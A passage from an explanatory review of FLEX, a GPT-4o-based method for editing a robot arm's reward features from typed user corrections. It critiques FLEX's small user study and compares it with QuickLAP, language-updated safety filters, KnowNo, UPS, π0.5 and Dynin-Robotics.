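| Task performance | p = 0.035 | not significant |
| Understanding what the user meant | p = 0.006 | p = 0.031 |
| Avoiding unintended changes | p = 0.047 | p = 0.074, not significant |
| Ease of use | not significant | not significant |
| Working together with the user | not significant | not significant |

Bild reports in *Teaching Robots What Really Matters* that FLEX had the highest average rating on all five aspects. But only four of the ten differences were significant, and none of those four were for ease of use or collaboration, two of Bild's examples. With 12 people, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, so these results do not show that the methods were equally easy to use. Two of the four significant p-values are close to 0.05. Lee and colleagues do not say whether they corrected for all ten comparisons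 together or for each aspect separately. If they corrected for each aspect separately, the stricter correction for all ten would make those two results less secure.

The study's format may explain why ease-of-use ratings differed so little. One of the two statements used to measure ease of use was "I had to keep correcting the robot." Every volunteer gave a correction at all five stages, however well the robot was doing, so even a perfect method might have received a poor rating.

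The clearest result is that people rated FLEX higher than the other two methods for understanding them. However, the paper leaves unclear whether ALGAE, one of those methods, received the typed corrections at all. If it did not, the volunteers spent five stages typing to a robot that could not respond to what they wrote. Lower ratings for ALGAE would then be expected, and the comparison would show very little about FLEX's three kinds of edit.

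The comparison with MFE is more reliable, because MFE's masking prompt does include the correction. People rated FLEX significantly higher than MFE for understanding, which is some evidence that it seemed more responsive. Their ratings of how well FLEX carried the cup, candle or ball were not significantly higher than MFE's.

Each person also used each method on a different task. If the bowling ball is harder to correct than the coffee, a method looks worse to whoever used it with the ball. Random pairing evens this out over a large group, but with 12 people, only about four tried each combination of method and task.

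Lee and colleagues left USF out of the user study without explaining why. A fourth method would have made the session longer, but USF had the best average of the three rivals on the grid, and it is the only one that can be used to test whether FLEX needs separate steps. The study therefore does not show whether ordinary users would notice a difference between FLEX and one simple prompt.

The paper does not support Infobae's report that the robot extended volunteers' typed corrections "in all cases" to objects they had not mentioned. It gives no count of how often FLEX protected an object that a volunteer had not named. In two thirds of the sessions' stages, volunteers were also using ALGAE or MFE, neither of which has a step for widening a feature.

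### Real sentences with real movements

Lee and colleagues later ran the learning process on a computer, using the volunteers' typed corrections and the experts' demonstrations from the physical Franka arm.

The input in this test is more realistic because volunteers' sentences can be vague or oddly worded, and real demonstrations are less exact than simulated ones. The researchers again scored the results by normalized reward and plotted them on a graph. FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the five stages and then kept its high scores. The other methods' scores fell as irrelevant features accumulated.

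"By the end" of the stages sounds slower than the one or two corrections FLEX needed with the researchers' own sentences, perhaps because a volunteer's first attempt might not name the right object. FLEX still worked with sentences that its makers had not written, which is probably the most encouraging result for everyday use.

The comparison with the other methods is harder to judge because Lee and colleagues do not say whether each method received only the corrections people typed while using it or a shared set. A shared set would give every method the same information, but some of the corrections would concern mistakes that a given method had not made. For example, if someone using MFE saw the candle pass over the paper towels and typed a complaint, the same sentence might make little sense as a response to a robot that had already avoided the towels.

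The test measures only whether the computer learns a reward that ranks paths correctly. The score does not reflect other difficulties that a physical arm would bring, such as coffee sloshing when the arm speeds up.

### Would a newer model need three steps?

All of these results come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model was old by the time the FLEX paper appeared in October 2026. According to an answer on a Microsoft support forum (2026), OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, although the retirement dates for developers were separate.

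Peng and colleagues also used GPT-4o for ALGAE, as did Amin and colleagues for GIFT, which makes results easier to compare across the three projects. But the result of comparing three steps with one prompt depends heavily on the model. Splitting a problem into small questions helps most when a model makes mistakes on the whole problem, and newer models are much better at following long instructions and checking several conditions at once.

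GIFT offers some support for splitting the work between prompts, since GPT-4o matched objects better after first stating the person's intent. But that evidence concerns the same model and only one of FLEX's prompts. Newer models often reason before they answer, so they might infer the intent without a separate prompt.

A newer model could also improve FLEX by lowering the error rates of ADD, GENERALIZE and MASK. The three steps might still be useful then because they leave a record of which feature changed and why, which makes a mistake easier to trace than in a list that a model has rewritten all at once. But a single prompt that produced the same list would save time, because FLEX needs eight prompts for the kitchen scenario that calls for all three edits.

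Researchers could settle this with fairly little work, because the scenarios and demonstrations already exist. They could give a current model the existing feature list and all of FLEX's instructions in one prompt, then compare it with FLEX on the same grids and five-stage sequences.

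## What FLEX leaves out: strength of preference, perception and doubt

A newer language model might make fewer editing mistakes, but some of FLEX's limitations are unrelated to the quality of its edits. FLEX does not account for how strongly a user holds a preference, relies on a text description of the table, and never asks the user to clarify what they meant. It also covers only slow handling of rigid objects. Other methods already address each of these limitations, but nobody has yet combined them with FLEX.

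### How much a feature counts

A correction like "Stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't change FLEX's weights, a limitation that *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges. Suppose path length and laptop intrusion both have a weight of −1. The robot picks path C from the earlier example (length 1.15, intrusion 0.1) because its reward is −1.25, compared with −1.3 for path B, the full detour. If the user then asks for more distance, the weights stay the same, so the robot takes path C again.

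Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, describe a method that can change the weight itself. (This is David Lee, not FLEX's Audrey Lee, but Dennler and Bobu worked on both projects.) The user pushes the robot off its path while speaking. A language model receives the sentence, the current weights and the effect of the push on each feature. It first marks the features that the sentence concerns, then proposes a shift in their weights and says how confident it is. QuickLAP combines the sentence and the push like this:

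change in weight = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here μ is the shift the language model proposes, and ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature. σ² measures uncertainty about the sentence and is close to zero when the model is confident. Λ measures how strongly the robot keeps the old weight, and is small for features the sentence concerns and large for the others.

Suppose the user pushes the arm from path C to path B, which lowers the intrusion by 0.1 and adds 0.15 to the length. The language model outputs a proposed shift of −1 for the laptop's weight, and Λ is 1 for that feature.

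| What the robot learns from | Length weight | Laptop weight | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push only | −0.85 | −1.10 | C |
| Push and a vague sentence (σ² = 4) | about −1 | −1.28 | C |
| Push and a clear sentence (σ² = 0.25) | about −1 | −1.82 | B |

From the push alone, the robot also infers that the user minds long paths less, because the push made the path longer. The user's sentence prevents this by indicating that the user pushed because of the laptop.

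In a simulated arm task, QuickLAP's error in the learned weights was 0.044, compared with 0.102 for learning from pushes alone, a reduction of 56%. In a driving simulation with a traffic cone and a puddle, the errors were 0.076 and 0.594, a reduction of 87%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of more than 70%, fits the driving result but not the arm result.

A version that used the language model's proposed shift but left the push out of the formula did about as well as the full QuickLAP method in both simulations. The push made a difference when 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car using a steering wheel and their voice. They said things like "move to the right lane", which did not match any of the car's features. The full method had significantly lower error than either the language-only version (p = 0.015) or pushes alone (p = 0.040). One participant said "coin" instead of "cone",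 and QuickLAP still interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

QuickLAP can't add a feature, so it wouldn't help a robot that had no feature for the laptop. FLEX could supply the features and QuickLAP could adjust their weights, but FLEX would erase QuickLAP's change the next time it refitted the weights, unless the robot also kept the push as evidence.

Some requests for more distance also require a change to the feature itself. FLEX's sample code for the arm ignores the laptop once the hand is 0.4 away, so a larger weight can push the cup out to 0.4 but no farther. Assuming the unit is meters, keeping the cup half a meter away would require new code with a wider margin. GPT-4o might not write it, because the list already contains a laptop feature.

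### Seeing the table

At a real table, a robot would have to produce FLEX's text description from its cameras. It would have to find each object, including a phone half hidden under a newspaper, and work out where it is relative to the arm. It would also have to infer properties that aren't directly visible, such as "electronic", from its identification of the object, so one wrong identification could make several properties wrong.

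Suppose the robot mistakes a closed laptop for a serving tray and lists it as "tray, metal, dishware". The electronics feature looks up every object with the property "electronic" and finds only the phone. A path over the laptop then gets the same score as a path over bare table, and no error message appears. Because the feature averages over matching objects, a weight learned with two devices applies in full to the phone, giving it twice as much protection as before.

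Such mistakes matter more for a widened feature than for a narrow one. Someone who has just warned the robot about a laptop will probably watch it. They may not be watching when the robot misses one of the unmentioned objects that the wider feature should also protect.

If the robot recognizes a phone but leaves "electronic" off its description, a correction from the user might not fix the problem. When the user types "Don't spill on my phone", ADD writes a function that looks up "phone", which works. But GENERALIZE may then rename the new feature to match the electronics feature, and the phone is unprotected again.

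*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids fixed property lists. The paper's wheeled robot has a depth camera and an object detector, OWLv2, that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. When someone says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", the detector draws a box around that part of the image, and the robot uses the depth measurements to turn the box into a zone on the floor. FLEX could in principle use such a detector to search for "electronic device".

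The wording of the phrase can greatly affect the size of the zone. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" produced a zone 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. In a hallway with an expensive rug, all the wordings produced zones of roughly the right size. GENERALIZE is designed to move from specific names to broader ones, so a detector might well be less accurate with its features than with the user's own words.

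### Limits that are not trade-offs

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one feature can outweigh the penalty on another, including the penalty for carrying coffee over a laptop. With weights of −1 for length and −2 for laptop intrusion, the direct path A has a reward of −1.9. If a stack of books blocks the usual detour and the only other detour has a length of 2.0, that detour's reward is −2.0, so the arm carries the coffee over the corner of the laptop. Most people would rather the arm stopped. A larger penalty for laptop intrusion would make the arm accept longer detours, but it would still cross the laptop if the detour were long enough.

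Santos and colleagues instead treat the zone as forbidden. Their software works out every position and heading from which the robot could no longer avoid the zone. An ordinary planner drives the robot until it is about to enter one of these states, and then a safety filter takes over and steers it away. When a new sentence adds a zone, the software updates its previous solution, which is faster than starting again.

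The researchers compared this language-based filter with three alternatives in the two simulated homes, and it was the only one that respected every limit. A planner given the same zones but no filter collided with something in the gym and drove over the rug in the hallway. A real robot using the filter respected the boundary of the taped-off area but took about 26 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 18 seconds for a planner that drove straight through the tape.

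Timing is a weakness. In one simulated test, the filter took three seconds to update, so a last-moment warning came too late to keep the robot out of the zone, though the robot then left as quickly as it could.

A robot arm would also be much harder to protect this way. The wheeled robot's state is three numbers, two for position and one for heading, and 50 possible values for each gives 125,000 states. With 50 values for each of its seven joints, a Franka arm would have about 780 billion, so the software would need an approximation, such as a neural network. A filter can protect only the zones that have been identified. Santos and colleagues say future work should calibrate the detector to give some assurance about what the robot may have missed.

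### Asking when unsure

FLEX acts on GPT-4o's best guess even when it is barely better than the alternatives. If someone types "Careful with that!" at a table with a laptop, a phone and a bowl, FLEX may pick the laptop and proceed as if the user had named it.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential way for a robot to decide when to ask. In its example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists several possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. The robot discards the unlikely options. If one remains, it acts, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

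The difficult part is deciding what counts as unlikely, because language models are often overconfident. The method, KnowNo, uses a statistical technique known as conformal prediction. The researchers first collect N situations in which they know the right answer. For each, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer. If they will accept an error rate of ε, the cutoff q is the score at this position when they sort the scores from lowest to highest:

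position of q = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. With 80 situations and an accepted error rate of 15%, q is the 69th score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. When the model gives the laptop 0.5, the phone 0.35 and the bowl 0.15, the robot asks whether the user meant the laptop or the phone.

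If the model is overconfident, q is high, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. On average, the options it keeps include the right answer at least 85% of the time, as long as new situations resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. That condition is hard to meet in a home, where both the objects and the people may differ from those in the calibration set.

In a test with a real arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials when it could ask for help using KnowNo and 38% without help. But it asked in 92% of the trials, which a user might find tiring. Setting the cutoff also required 400 examples, which took between an hour and a half and four hours to label. KnowNo also shares FLEX's perception gap, because its guarantee depends on the text describing all the relevant objects correctly.

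KnowNo also assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system, UPS, samples ten possible movements from a learned control program and predicts how each would turn out. A model that handles both images and text describes these outcomes in words, and a second model compares the descriptions with the instruction. If one outcome clearly fits, the robot acts, and if several might fit, it asks the person which they meant. If none fits, it asks a person to take over the controls and show it what to do.

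UPS also has the language model list what the person might have meant before judging the movements. For example, someone might say to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side" when all ten sampled movements go to the right. A model that judges the movements without this step tends to approve them. If it first lists the possibility that the person is left-handed, it is more likely to detect that none of them goes left.

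Yuan and colleagues set the cutoff with 80 examples and tested UPS on a simulated task and two tasks with a real Franka arm. In ambiguous cases, asking raised the success rate by a further 15% over choosing among the movements without calibration. In the cup task, when the robot needed physical help, people had to intervene for about 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. A spoken question counts as a single time step, so these figures are a poor measure of how annoying the questions were.

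MASK would be a natural place to add something like this to FLEX, because GPT-4o already replies with a single 1 or 0 for each feature, much like choosing an option in KnowNo. When the user types "Ignore what I said about the bowl, just avoid the laptop", the command may leave it unclear whether the cup's tilt still matters. If both answers passed the cutoff, the robot could ask, "Should I still keep the cup upright?" rather than risk a spill.

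### Fast movements and soft objects

FLEX's researchers limit it to slow movements and rigid objects because words can usually describe the features that matter in those cases. When a robot folds a towel, the trajectories that FLEX scores describe the arm but not the towel's changing shape. GPT-4o could name a feature such as `towel_wrinkles`, but the program would have no data to compute it from. Fast movements are less clear-cut. A program could estimate a coffee cup's acceleration from its successive positions, but whether the coffee sloshes also depends on the liquid.

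Vision-language-action models avoid this problem by learning to turn camera images and words into movement without a list of features in between. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model can hang up towels, make beds and clean a kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes in a home that was not in its training data. It learned by imitation from about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in homes and a much larger amount from other sources, such as other kinds of robots and the web. Those other sources supplied 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training.

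π0.5 works in two stages. From the images and the overall instruction, it first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then produces the movement from the images and the subtask, without using the original instruction. If someone says "Clear the table, but keep the coffee away from my laptop", the warning affects the movement only if it gets into the subtask, just as a warning to FLEX has to reach the feature list.

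*Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model from Seoul National University. It turns words, images and movements into one sequence of symbols and learns to fill in whatever part is hidden. It can predict what the robot should do, or how the scene will look after the next action or once the task is complete. The team trained it on about 1.33 million trajectories from 48 datasets and then adapted it separately to each test setting. It succeeded in 98.1% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and in an average of 78.4% across four kinds of task with a real Franka arm.

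A person can check the predicted image of the finished task before the robot moves, but the image would not show whether the robot will carry the coffee around the laptop or over it, because the cup ends up in the same place either way. The predictions of the next scene could reveal more about the route, if someone looked at them all.

How these systems handle a correction differs in kind:

| | FLEX | π0.5 | Dynin-Robotics | UPS |
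|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a correction changes | The feature list, and then the weights | The words the model acts on | The words the model acts on | The instruction, or a small added network if a person takes the controls |
| How long it lasts | Until a later edit changes or removes the feature | As long as the words stay in the input | As long as the words stay in the input | Permanently, if a person took the controls and the network learned from it |
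| What a person can inspect | Feature names, code and weights | The next subtask | Predicted images | Written descriptions of predicted outcomes |
| Robot data | Demonstrations for each task (number not reported) | About 400 hours in homes, plus data from other robots | About 1.33 million trajectories, plus data for each setting | 100 demonstrations and 250 robot runs for each real-arm task |

Developers could make a spoken correction permanent in π0.5 or Dynin-Robotics by adding examples of it to the training data, but that is a job for a company rather than the robot's user. UPS makes lasting changes with less work. It adds a network that learns the difference between what the robot was going to do and what the person did, and it leaves the original control program unchanged. Nobody can read that network to tell whether it learned to avoid the laptop or just that corner of the table.

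A correction in words also works only if the words affect what the model does. The Seoul team replaced the instructions in two simulated tasks with random text of the same length. Success fell more for π0.5 than for Mimic-Video, a model built on video prediction, so π0.5 relied more on the content of the instructions.

Nobody has tested FLEX against π0.5 or Dynin-Robotics, and their results can't be compared across papers because a success rate counts completed tasks, while FLEX's normalized reward measures how closely a path matches a preference. A robot could complete every task and still carry coffee over a laptop against the user's preference.

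The two approaches might also work together. UPS and Dynin-Robotics can both generate several possible movements and choose among them, and a FLEX feature list could guide that choice. The learned model would handle the towel, and a readable rule about electronics would reject movements that bring the coffee too close to the phone. The robot would still need to know where the phone is.
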